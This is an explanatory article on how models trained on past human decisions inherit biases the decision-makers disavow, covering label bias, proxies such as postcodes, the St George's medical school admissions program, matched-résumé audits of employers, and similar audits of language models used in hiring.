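# Machine learning from human decisions that carry biases the decision-makers disavow

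## How a model copies past decisions, and what it means to disavow them

Universities, employers, lenders and courts keep records of whom they admitted, interviewed, lent to and released. Developers use those records to train machine-learning models that make or guide the same kinds of decision. Online platforms similarly train models on clicks, and AI companies train them on people's ratings of a model's answers. Some of these records contain discrimination, by race, sex or another trait, that the decision-makers or their institutions say is wrong. A model trained on them can reproduce the discrimination, increase it or, under some conditions, reverse it. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) sets out the problem for American employment law. It argues that an algorithm can inherit the prejudice of earlier decision-makers through its data, almost always without any programmer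 intending it, although advocates of data mining had promised to take human prejudice out of decisions.

### What the label records

The usual method is supervised learning. A developer assembles examples, each with inputs (an applicant's grades, work history, postcode) and a label, the answer the model should learn to give ("invited to interview"). A training procedure adjusts the model until its output, normally a score, is as close as possible to the labels. The developer then applies the model to new people. With yes-or-no labels, the score is an estimated probability, so 0.7 means that about 70% of past applicants with inputs like these got a yes. No step in the procedure checks whether the yes was right. Past decisions serve as what the lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016) call "examples of correctly rendered determinations", and if prejudice shaped them, the learned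 rule will carry the same prejudice. The standard test does not catch this, because developers test a model on records they held back from training. Those records come from the same decision-makers, so a model that copies their prejudice does well on the test.

A decision label records what a person decided, such as "invited to interview". An outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as "repaid the loan". The developer can often choose which label to use, and that choice can itself disadvantage a group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of "seldom late", a label that would count against poorer employees who live far from the city centre and have a longer journey to work.

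Label bias is a systematic difference, by group, between the recorded label and the quantity it is meant to represent. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, illustrate it with an American health survey in which everyone took a blood test for diabetes and reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with it. People who see a doctor less often are less likely to have been diagnosed. A model trained on the diagnoses underestimated the true risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was an input. Outcome labels can also be biased. Medical spending, for example, is a poor measure of medical need if white patients spend more than equally sick Black patients.

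Outcome labels are also incomplete. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, in which outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker selected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering it as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Repayment records showed whether the model was right to reject applicants the human loan officers had approved, but there were no records for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have approved. Those applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the uncertainty about the model grows in proportion to their share of the total. If the officers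 were prejudiced, these are the people one most wants to know about. Under some conditions, this kind of selection can also produce a bias reversal, in which the model favors the group the selector disfavored.

Decision labels have no such gaps, since every applicant got a yes or a no. That makes them convenient, and in hiring or admissions they may be the only labels available.

### Two groups and a postcode

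Deleting the protected trait from the inputs often fails to prevent a model from copying bias because of proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about the trait.

A panel has judged applicants from two groups, A and B, each with 500 qualified applicants. It accepted 400 of the qualified applicants in A (80%) and 300 of those in B (60%). The groups are equally qualified, so the 20-point difference is an unwarranted disparity. A developer trains a model on the panel's decisions and, trying to be fair, removes the column for group but keeps the one for postcode. In one postcode live 90% of B and 10% of A, and the qualified applicants are alike in every other respect.

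The model's best prediction for each person is the panel's acceptance rate among people with the same inputs:

| Qualified applicants | From A | From B | Accepted by the panel | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the postcode | 50 | 450 | 40 + 270 = 310 | 62% |
| Without it | 450 | 50 | 360 + 30 = 390 | 78% |

Members of A therefore score 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 62 = 76.4 on average, and members of B score 0.9 × 62 + 0.1 × 78 = 63.6. The gap is 12.8 points, smaller than the panel's 20, because postcode only partly matches group. The 50 members of B who live elsewhere get the higher score, and the 50 members of A who live in the postcode get the lower one. Deleting the group column has removed a little over a third of the disparity. If postcode had matched group exactly, the gap would have remained 20 points.

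But suppose the institution gives its 500 places to the people with the highest scores. Everyone without the postcode scores 78 and everyone with it scores 62, so the places go to the 500 people without it, 450 from A and 50 from B. Then 90% of A and 10% of B get places, a gap of 80 percentage points, four times the panel's.

Part of the increase comes from having only 500 places when the panel accepted 700 people. With 700 places, a lottery among people with the postcode would fill the last 200, and 94% of A and 46% of B would get in, which is still a gap of 48 points. The rest of the increase comes from the cutoff, because a ranking keeps the order of the scores but not the distance between them. If the panel had accepted 71% of A and 69% of B, the two scores would be 70.8 and 69.2, and a ranking for 500 places would still admit 90% of A and 10% of B.

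Real applicants differ in more than their address, and good grades would lift some people in the postcode over the line. How much a ranking enlarges a bias therefore depends on how large the bias is relative to everything else that affects the score. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured this on 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then deliberately biased the scores, adding an average of *b* points for men and subtracting as much for women, and trained a model on the biased scores and the text of the applications, with no field for gender. As *b* rose from 0 to 2.5, the share of women in the top-ranked 20% fell to almost zero, and the true quality of the admitted class also fell. A *b* of 2.5 is a large bias,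 since it creates a five-point gap between men and women when most applicants score between 10 and 17. The experiment doesn't measure how biased real panels are.

Islev and colleagues' mathematics has the same structure as the postcode example. They define a model's bias as the average change in score when the same application presents its author as a man instead of a woman. For a model that predicts the spoiled scores as well as its inputs allow, this equals the bias it would have had with true scores, plus 2*b* times the change in the probability, judged from the inputs, that the applicant is male. They estimated that change at 91 percentage points. In the postcode example, moving someone out of the postcode lowers the probability of belonging to B by 80 points, and 0.8 × 20 gives the 16-point gap between the two scores. Islev and colleagues also tried removing names, pronouns, titles and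 similar signals from the applications. A model given the scrubbed text of one random man and one random woman could still identify which was which about 81% of the time, and there was no longer a single feature, like the postcode, to delete.

Developers have a reason to keep proxies, too. The postcode carries no information about who is qualified, but it helps predict the panel's decisions, so a developer who judges inputs by predictive accuracy will leave it in. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when labels are biased, an extra input can improve the prediction of the label while worsening the prediction of what the label stands for. This contradicts the common view that more data can only help. When the labels are sound, deleting the trait can itself do harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a diabetes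 model without race as an input would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened, even though a test should have benefited them.

The example also assumes a column showing who is qualified, which no real file contains. Without it, rates of 80% and 60% could reflect a biased panel or a real difference between the applicants. Label bias is "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", according to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, so researchers turn to experiments such as the correspondence audit, in which they send out matched applications that differ only in a signal of the applicant's group. A biased model also doesn't prove that the panel was biased. Before Islev and colleagues altered any scores, their model marked the male version of an application 0.67 points lower on average. They suspect that the model lacked relevant information that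 correlated with gender, and used gender as a substitute. When they added richer inputs, the bias almost vanished.

### Four situations behind the word "disavow"

Suppose the panel's bias is real, and the panel says that such treatment is wrong. The bias is then disavowed, because the pattern in the panel's decisions conflicts with its stated norm, the standard it professes. Disavowed bias covers several quite different situations, and anyone who wants to learn from the records has reason to respond differently to each.

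A recruiter may sincerely believe that race should not count and fail to notice that it does, perhaps because they make a quick judgment before a considered one. In that case, the stated norm is good evidence of what the recruiter wants, and the pattern in the records is a mistake by the recruiter's own standards. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, base their method on the assumption that a true, unbiased label exists and that the agent who assigned the recorded one meant to be accurate. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) models the mistake by assuming that each positive label in group B flips to negative with a fixed probability. A probability of one in four would turn the panel's 80% into 60%. A developer who knew that probability could correct for the flipped labels, but cannot learn it from the records alone. A recruiter who sincerely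 holds the norm has a motive to review the doubtful files once the pattern is pointed out, and the second set of answers may make better labels.

Another recruiter rejects the same candidates deliberately and claims to accept the norm because the law or colleagues expect it. The records might look identical, but the claim doesn't show what this recruiter wants, and reviewing the files again would probably produce the same labels with more plausible justifications. The data also deserve more suspicion. *Fairness in Machine Learning* describes "masking", in which a prejudiced decision-maker skews data collection, chooses inputs too coarse to judge one group accurately, or insists that past decisions are an impartial set of examples. The developer therefore needs evidence that the recruiter does not control, such as an audit or labels from someone else. The reason for correcting the model is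 now that applicants are owed equal treatment, whatever this recruiter prefers.

These two recruiters are hard to tell apart from outside. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* summarizes a study by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, in which young men with fictitious résumés applied for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee, some of them presenting a drug conviction. Months later the researchers telephoned the same employers, and more than 60% said they were somewhat or very likely to hire a drug offender, whatever the applicant's race. But they had called back only 17% of the white applicants with a record and 5% of the Black ones. The employers may have been lying, deceiving themselves, or bad at predicting what they would do. The person who answered the telephone may also not have been the person who had sorted the applications.

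In that last case the disavowal belongs to an institution whose staff do not follow its policy. No individual need be inconsistent, because the people who wrote the policy mean it and the people who handle the files may never have accepted it. A developer can use the written policy as a target and consult someone with the authority to interpret it. If some offices followed the policy more closely than others, their decisions make better examples. But the policy is not evidence that the labels comply with it. Kang, DeCelles and colleagues, in *Whitened résumés*, studied applicants who play down their race on paper. Minority applicants were half as likely to do so when a job advertisement mentioned diversity, as the University of Toronto's *Applying to a company that boasts of its diversity?* reports. Yet résumés that concealed race drew more than twice as many callbacks as those that did not,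 with or without a diversity statement in the advertisement. On this evidence, training only on the choices of employers that say they value diversity would not reduce the bias a model learns.

Sometimes the people who disavow a bias are not the ones who held it. A university might have decades of files from admissions officers who openly preferred men. Those officers decided as they meant to, so it would be wrong to model them as fair judges who made occasional errors, and nobody can ask them to reconsider. Their preference also affected the data beyond the labels, because women who expected a refusal may never have applied, and those whom the university refused had no chance to show how they would have done. Barocas and Selbst warn that when data result from past intentional discrimination, there is often no obvious way to adjust them. It may be better to discard the old labels and have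 present staff judge a sample of the files under the present norm, though this takes time and money and brings in any bias the staff have not noticed in themselves.

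## St George's medical school: a program fitted to an admissions panel

In an early case, a computer program took over the first stage of admissions from a panel of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1980s the school received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. About a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those received an offer, so an applicant's chances depended mostly on the first reading of the forms. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read them. In the 1970s he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote a program to imitate them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

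According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen wanted the program to save staff time and hoped it would remove inconsistencies in their work. He kept modifying it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. That year the panel and the program both graded the applicants, and the match persuaded the administrators that the program could replace the panel. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

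In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke and the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The Commission published its findings in February 1988. It found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination and estimated that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives the same number but describes all 60 as non-Caucasian. Sixty people are 3% of the applicants, but equal to about 12% of the roughly 500 who were interviewed.

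### Fifteen points for a name

The national application form from the Universities' Central Council on Admissions (UCCA) had no question about race. The school inferred it from each applicant's surname and place of birth, classed the applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and included that classification in the score. According to IEEE Spectrum's account of the Commission's findings, an applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

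Collier describes seeing this happen in a blog post called *A Racist Episode*. In November 1986 he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and saw questions on the screen about the applicant's sex and ethnicity. At Collier's request, Evans entered the applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When he entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score was 37. Evans explained that the school would interview the first and reject the second. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties IEEE Spectrum reports. However, IEEE Spectrum says the program subtracted points for race and sex, while in Collier's account a high score was bad, so the program must have added them.

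Collier's test was a correspondence audit with a single application, and it took him a few minutes. He couldn't have tested the panel this way, because assessors who had graded a form would remember it when it came back under another name, and two assessors grading one version each might disagree for reasons unrelated to race. The program kept no memory of the first version, so only the change to the form could alter its score. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that the Commission caught St George's only because the school had written its bias into a program. Researchers have since built models of decision-makers to expose discrimination, which the St George's program did only by accident.

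Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The 1979 test is only weak evidence for this. IEEE Spectrum takes the 90–95% match to mean that the program and the panel agreed on that share of applicants, which would leave 100 to 200 disagreements among 2,000. On the Commission's estimate, removing the penalties would have changed at most about 120 decisions a year, with 60 people gaining an interview and 60 others losing one. A program with no penalties might therefore have agreed with the panel only six percentage points less often, and one with somewhat heavier penalties than the panel's could have passed the same test. The test shows that the program's decisions resembled the panel's overall, but the program may still have given race a different weight.

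Making selection consistent, as Franglen intended, could also have changed which applicants the bias harmed. Suppose that half the assessors had marked non-European names down by 30 points and the other half had not marked them down at all. A program fitted to the whole panel would deduct the average, 15 points, from every applicant with such a name. Under the panel, applicants 10 and 20 points clear of the cutoff would each have had an even chance, depending on who read their forms. Under the program, the first would always fail and the second would always pass. Nobody seems to have recorded how much the St George's assessors differed, so the size of this effect is unknown. The program did treat identical entries identically, but the school had made race one of the entries.

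One possible defense is that a foreign name or birthplace stood in for something relevant, such as poor English. Lowry and Macpherson rejected this because everyone who applied on a UCCA form would have had a good command of the language.

### Why the admission figures looked good

St George's had a better record on race than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

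The share of a school's students who have non-European names is little evidence of discrimination unless the share among applicants is also known. If 20% of a school's equally qualified applicants have such names but only 12% of its entrants do, the school is rejecting them disproportionately. A school where the shares are 4% of applicants and 5% of entrants is not, though its student body looks much less diverse. In the 1980s nobody could make this comparison, because the application form did not record race.

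The 12% also reflects admissions made before the program was in use. It comes from a survey in which Burke and Collier counted the names of students who sat their final examinations between 1982 and 1984. On a five-year course, those students would have entered in the late 1970s, when the panel was still choosing by hand. So the panel that Franglen copied had produced a figure that compared well with other schools.

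Younge offers another explanation for the school's failure to notice. Many non-Caucasian students got in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places after exam results are out. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came by this route, against 11% of Caucasian entrants. By then applicants had grades, which were harder to discount than an application form. But clearing can't account for the whole non-Caucasian share of the intake. In an intake of 150 that was 12% non-Caucasian, 18 students would be non-Caucasian, about 7 of them from clearing. Without any clearing entrants, about 11 of the remaining 129 students would be non-Caucasian, or 9%, which is still well above Westminster's share. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years, but it suggests that the school could have looked good by comparison even without clearing.

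The Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the UCCA form so that schools could compare applicants with entrants. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that minorities had to identify themselves to get protection. UCCA began monitoring applicants by race in 1990. The Commission also recommended training for everyone involved in selection and said that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage. It said that staff who use a program in selection have a duty to find out what the program contains. The Commission could have served the school with a formal non-discrimination notice but chose not to.

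St George's cooperated with the inquiry and scrapped the program. It tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. If up to 60 people a year missed out on an interview because of the program during the four years that Collier says it was in use, the total could have reached 240. At the usual rate of 70% of interviewees, about 170 of them would have received offers, though people near the cutoff might have done worse than average at interview.

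Scrapping the program could not remove the selectors' bias it had been fitted to, and applicants from ethnic minorities were also at a disadvantage at schools that had no such program. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and other predictors, they found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were inferring race from names, much as St George's had done. The disadvantage had shrunk since 1986. McManus and colleagues recommended anonymous application forms and selection after examination results, so that schools would not have to rely on referees'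 estimates of grades.

### A rule that a person adjusted

Franglen built the St George's program by studying the panel's choices, writing a scoring rule and revising it by hand until its scores matched the panel's. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* lists the program as an AI system. It was not machine learning in the modern sense, but Franglen was still fitting a rule to decision labels. Including race brought the scores closer to the panel's, which gave him the same reason to keep it that a modern developer has to keep a proxy.

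The St George's program differs partly in how race got into the score. A learning algorithm can pick up a proxy for race without anyone having thought about race, but at St George's somebody had to decide that the program needed to know whether an applicant was Caucasian, and somebody had to supply the answer for every applicant whose form lacked it. That makes it much harder to describe the bias as having slipped in unseen.

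A hand-written rule is also easier to inspect and repair. Anyone with access to the program could have found the penalty for a non-European name and deleted it without changing the other weights. A learned model is harder to repair because other inputs that correlate with a deleted one can stand in for it. Even at St George's, the repair would have been undone if someone had adjusted the remaining weights to match the panel again.

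Yet inspection had little effect for years. When staff reviewed the program and noticed that names and birthplaces affected the scores, Franglen assured them that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference, according to IEEE Spectrum. The rules did come from that data, but this explained the source of the penalties without giving any reason to think they were right.

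### Who knew, and what they did to the people who told

The school said it had no idea the program took account of race and that nobody had raised the point when staff reviewed it. Collier's account contradicts this. He writes that a senior committee examined the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans raised the discrimination with his line manager, who told him to keep it confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", according to an internal memo. When Collier told Franglen in 1986 that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." He may have meant an earlier version of the program or the panel before it, but either way the reply suggests he already knew of the bias.

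Later writers have often described the case as an accident. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) calls it a real-world example of unconscious bias, and one of the AI Incident Database's machine-assigned classifications marks it as unintentional. That description fits some of the staff, since the Commission criticized many staff members for not knowing what the program contained. But it also criticized those who knew and failed to report it.

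Colleagues' treatment of the two lecturers also indicates how firmly the school held its stated norm. Collier writes that most colleagues vilified and ostracized him. They told him he had brought the school into disrepute, that it would have to bear the consequences, and that he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. Someone who believed discrimination was wrong could still have said all this out of loyalty or fear for the school's reputation. But some also said the school now risked being overrun by poor-quality Black and minority ethnic students. Anyone who believed that would have thought the penalties useful, not a mistake to correct. The evidence comes mainly from Collier, writing more than thirty years later, and he doesn't say how many colleagues took this view.

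If Collier quotes it accurately, the 1984 memo is stronger evidence because its author was not writing for the public. A manager who saw nothing objectionable in the program would have had little reason to hide it from a colleague known for working on discrimination. The secrecy suggests that the manager knew which norm the school was supposed to follow and did not want anyone to enforce it.

The panel's records mixed at least three of the situations that "disavow" can describe. Some assessors may have marked applicants down without noticing, others knew and kept quiet, and the school professed a standard that its admissions office did not apply. No one could tell from the scores alone which assessors would have given better answers on a second look.

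The school adopted the measures the inquiry demanded, which Collier credits to fair-minded colleagues. He eventually became a professor and received a public apology. Burke had predicted that colleagues would treat Collier as a traitor to the school's "white tribe" and would go easier on Burke himself, who had never belonged to it. But Burke's career seems to have suffered more in the long run. Camden New Journal's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* reports that the school met him with "quiet hostility" and reduced his role as a consultant, and that he never became a professor.

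## Matched-résumé experiments on employers and on language models

Joe Collier tested the St George's program by having the same applicant entered under two identities. This would not work on a person, so correspondence audits compare responses across many employers and randomly assign names to applicants.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known American example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, and vice versa. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. From Massachusetts birth certificates, they picked first names much more common in one racial group than the other. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which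 were distinctively Black in the records but did not seem so to many people. For each help-wanted advertisement, they usually sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black name. Then they counted the employers' calls and emails.

One résumé may be better than another in ways nobody recorded. But when names are randomly assigned to thousands of résumés, both kinds of name appear equally often on good and bad ones, so a systematic difference in callbacks has to come from the name. Earlier studies that sent actors to interviews supported that inference less strongly, because no two actors are identical and these actors knew the study's purpose.

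Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés in 2001 and 2002. Résumés with White-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight more years of experience would have.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. The penalty was larger for better applicants, so a model trained on these decisions could not be corrected by adding a constant to every Black applicant's score. Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned home addresses at random, and employers called back applicants from wealthier, Whiter or better-educated neighborhoods more often. A model could therefore learn to use the postcode even if it never saw a name.

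### Large employers, firm by firm

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed an experiment to find out whether most employers discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot, which an average over 1,300 advertisements doesn't show. Between October 2019 and April 2021 they sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send every job four pairs of applications, with one Black and one White name in each pair. Within 30 days the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

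That gap of 2.1 percentage points is smaller than Bertrand and Mullainathan's, and it varied widely between companies. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of them. The gaps varied little with the outside software that ran the companies' hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies.

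Employers contacted men and women at the same rate on average because some companies, especially clothing retailers, preferred women, others preferred men, and these biases canceled out. If a developer pooled all these records, the average contact rates would show no gender bias in the labels, but a model that could see the employer or the industry might still learn both biases.

In *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), the same economists named the companies and graded 97 of them. The two with the worst grade for race were AutoNation, a car dealer, and Genuine Parts, which sells car parts under the NAPA brand. AutoNation contacted applicants with White names 43% more often and Genuine Parts 33% more often, according to *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*, a New York Times article reprinted by WRAL TechWire. Kline and colleagues'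 best estimate for the pair is lower, at 24% on average. The largest of 97 noisy measurements is probably large partly by luck, so their method pulls extreme results toward the middle. Fourteen companies got the best grade, with an average gap of 3%.

The grades are less reliable for any single company than for groups of companies. Disney's measured gap favored Black names, with a wide margin of error. But a second version of the grading, which also used each company's industry, put Disney in the worst group, because most of the Disney jobs sampled were in its shops and other companies in that retail category had done badly. Kline and colleagues say that pooling by industry improves accuracy on average but can be wrong about a firm that is unlike others in its industry, and that their estimates are not a legal finding against anyone.

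### Equal opportunity on paper

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers who advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated résumés with Black names no better than other employers did. This agrees with the result of the whitened-résumé experiment.

Genuine Parts responded to its grade by saying it was "always evaluating our practices to ensure inclusivity and break down barriers", according to WRAL TechWire. AutoNation did not comment. Racial gaps tended to be smaller at companies with centralized hiring, but not at those with a chief diversity officer, diversity training or a diverse board. Kline and colleagues judged centralization from the voicemails left for their invented applicants, with calls from only a few telephone numbers suggesting a central office. Messages from local managers often sounded rushed, and some asked whether the applicant could start the next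 day.

This is a correlation, and companies that centralize hiring may differ in other ways. But it fits the case of an institution whose staff don't follow its policy, since a local parts-shop manager, not head office, made the recorded decision. Kline suspects that implicit bias enters when managers hire in a hurry. If so, many of these managers might also disown the pattern if they saw it, though the experiment provides no evidence about what they believed.

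The companies have faced little outside pressure. In May 2024 the Legal Defense Fund (2024), a civil rights organization, asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, to investigate both. An agency spokesperson had already told the Times that the EEOC could not open an investigation based on an academic study.

The gap between professed norms and callbacks is also old. *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) cites surveys in which support for a right to discriminate fell sharply after 1970, but discrimination in callbacks has not fallen to match. *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) pooled 28 American experiments covering 55,842 applications. It found that since 1989, White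 applicants had received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latinos. The Black–White gap had not changed in 25 years, though there was modest evidence that discrimination against Latinos had declined. The 2022 paper extended the analysis to 90 experiments in six countries and again found little change in the United States. Discrimination fell in France, from a very high level, and there was some evidence of a rise in the Netherlands. A developer therefore can't assume that recent hiring records are less biased than those of the 1990s.

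### What a gap in callbacks leaves open

Names suggest class as well as race, so employers might be reacting to perceived poverty. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given it to their children, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues have a stronger test, based on an online survey they cite in which people's guesses about income and education varied about as much among names of the same race as between races. If employers were reacting to class, contact rates should also vary widely among Black names and among White names. In the experiment, contact rates for names of the same race and sex differed no more than chance would produce.

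The experiments also measure only callbacks, so they can't show who would have been hired or at what wage. This matters less for machine learning, where developers often use "invited to interview" as the label. The restriction to entry-level jobs filled through public advertisements matters more, because the results may not apply to senior posts or to hiring through acquaintances.

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a subtler objection. Employers have to guess at qualities a résumé leaves out. They might think Black and White applicants are equal on average but believe that these hidden qualities vary more among White applicants. If employers call applicants they expect to clear a high bar, more White applicants would then seem to qualify. If hidden quality follows a bell curve, a spread only 14% narrower for Black applicants is enough to turn a callback rate of 9.65%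 into 6.45%. With a low bar, the same belief would favor Black applicants, so even the direction of the gap could depend on how good the researchers made the résumés.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, replied that an experiment can estimate the difference in spread if it varies the applicants' credentials, because one extra credential should matter less to the decision when hidden qualities vary more. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, credentials mattered less for Black names. If employers value the same credential equally in both groups, that points to a wider spread for Black applicants, whereas the innocent explanation requires a narrower one. When Neumark applied his correction to those data, the evidence of discrimination remained and, if anything, grew stronger. Under either explanation, the employers treated the same résumé differently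 because of the name, which the norm of equal treatment forbids whatever their reasons. Heckman and Siegelman's objection is stronger against using the measured gap to estimate the bias that real applicants face, since their résumés will differ from the invented ones.

An average gap doesn't identify which decisions were wrong, and this is the most serious limit for someone with a file of past decisions. The table compares three audits. One of them, *Do black lives matter to employers?*, covers applicants in Boston and Philadelphia with a background in policing, firefighting or code enforcement, before the killing of George Floyd in 2020. The last two columns show what would have to change for Black names to get callbacks at the White rate.

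| Audit | White names | Black names | Callbacks lost by Black names | Share of their refusals to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 33% | 3.4% |
| *Do black lives matter to employers?* | 24.5% | 17.9% | 27% | 8.0% |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 8% | 2.7% |

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, résumés with Black names received a third fewer callbacks than they would have received with White names. The missing callbacks account for only about 78 of these résumés' 2,278 refusals, and the data don't show which ones. The other 2,200 would have been refused under a White name too. (If some employers favored Black names, the number of wrongly refused résumés is higher, because the two biases partly cancel.) A developer could equalize the callback rates by relabeling 3.4% of these refusals at random, but most of the relabeled résumés would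 be ones that employers would have refused under either name.

The results for each advertisement don't show which employers discriminated either. Of 1,323 employers, 1,103 called nobody. Among the rest, 111 favored the White names, 46 favored the Black names and 63 treated them equally. An employer with one vacancy may have called only the applicant whose résumé it liked best, so some of the 111 may not have discriminated. Knowing the company helps somewhat. Kline and colleagues estimate that employers discriminated against Black names in at least 7% of all the jobs in their experiment, and in at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 companies they identified as likely to discriminate.

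### The same experiment on language models

Employers can now ask a large language model to read applications. Such a model learns from an enormous body of text and is then trained further to give answers that people or its developer approve of. Unlike the models discussed so far, it doesn't need past hiring decisions to imitate. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model can rate an applicant from a short description of the task. If it discriminates, the cause is not necessarily any particular employer's records.

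An early result looked much like the human pattern. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. White names came out significantly ahead in 85.1% of tests and female names in only 11.1%. These figures count how often a preference appeared, so a small but consistent advantage could produce them.

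By contrast, Gaebler and colleagues found that models that answer questions rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applicants from 1 to 5, with smaller differences in Mistral's models. The pattern persisted when the researchers reran the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, once with an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines and once with the district's name replaced by that of a mostly White district in West Virginia.

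The results for race have been less consistent than those for sex. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés. Women again scored higher than similar men, but Black men scored lower than similar White men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

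In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that gaps in interview rates between demographic groups depended on the set-up. With a simple prompt, an instruction to avoid bias could eliminate the gaps. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% appeared, always in favor of Black and female candidates. A strict cutoff would tend to expose a small preference, for the same reason that ranking enlarged the panel's bias in the postcode example, whereas a model that accepts nearly everyone has few opportunities to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks also tested a remedy that edits the model's internal representations of race and sex.

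The most recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), is also the closest in design to the experiments on employers. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real job postings and names from the two American studies to build 24,024 pairs of applicants identical except for a Black or White name. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 points, almost exactly the gap Kline and colleagues had measured in companies. (Gao and colleagues cite a lower figure for the companies, 1.6 points, and so describe the model's gap as larger.) Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant preference. GPT-3.5 also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points.

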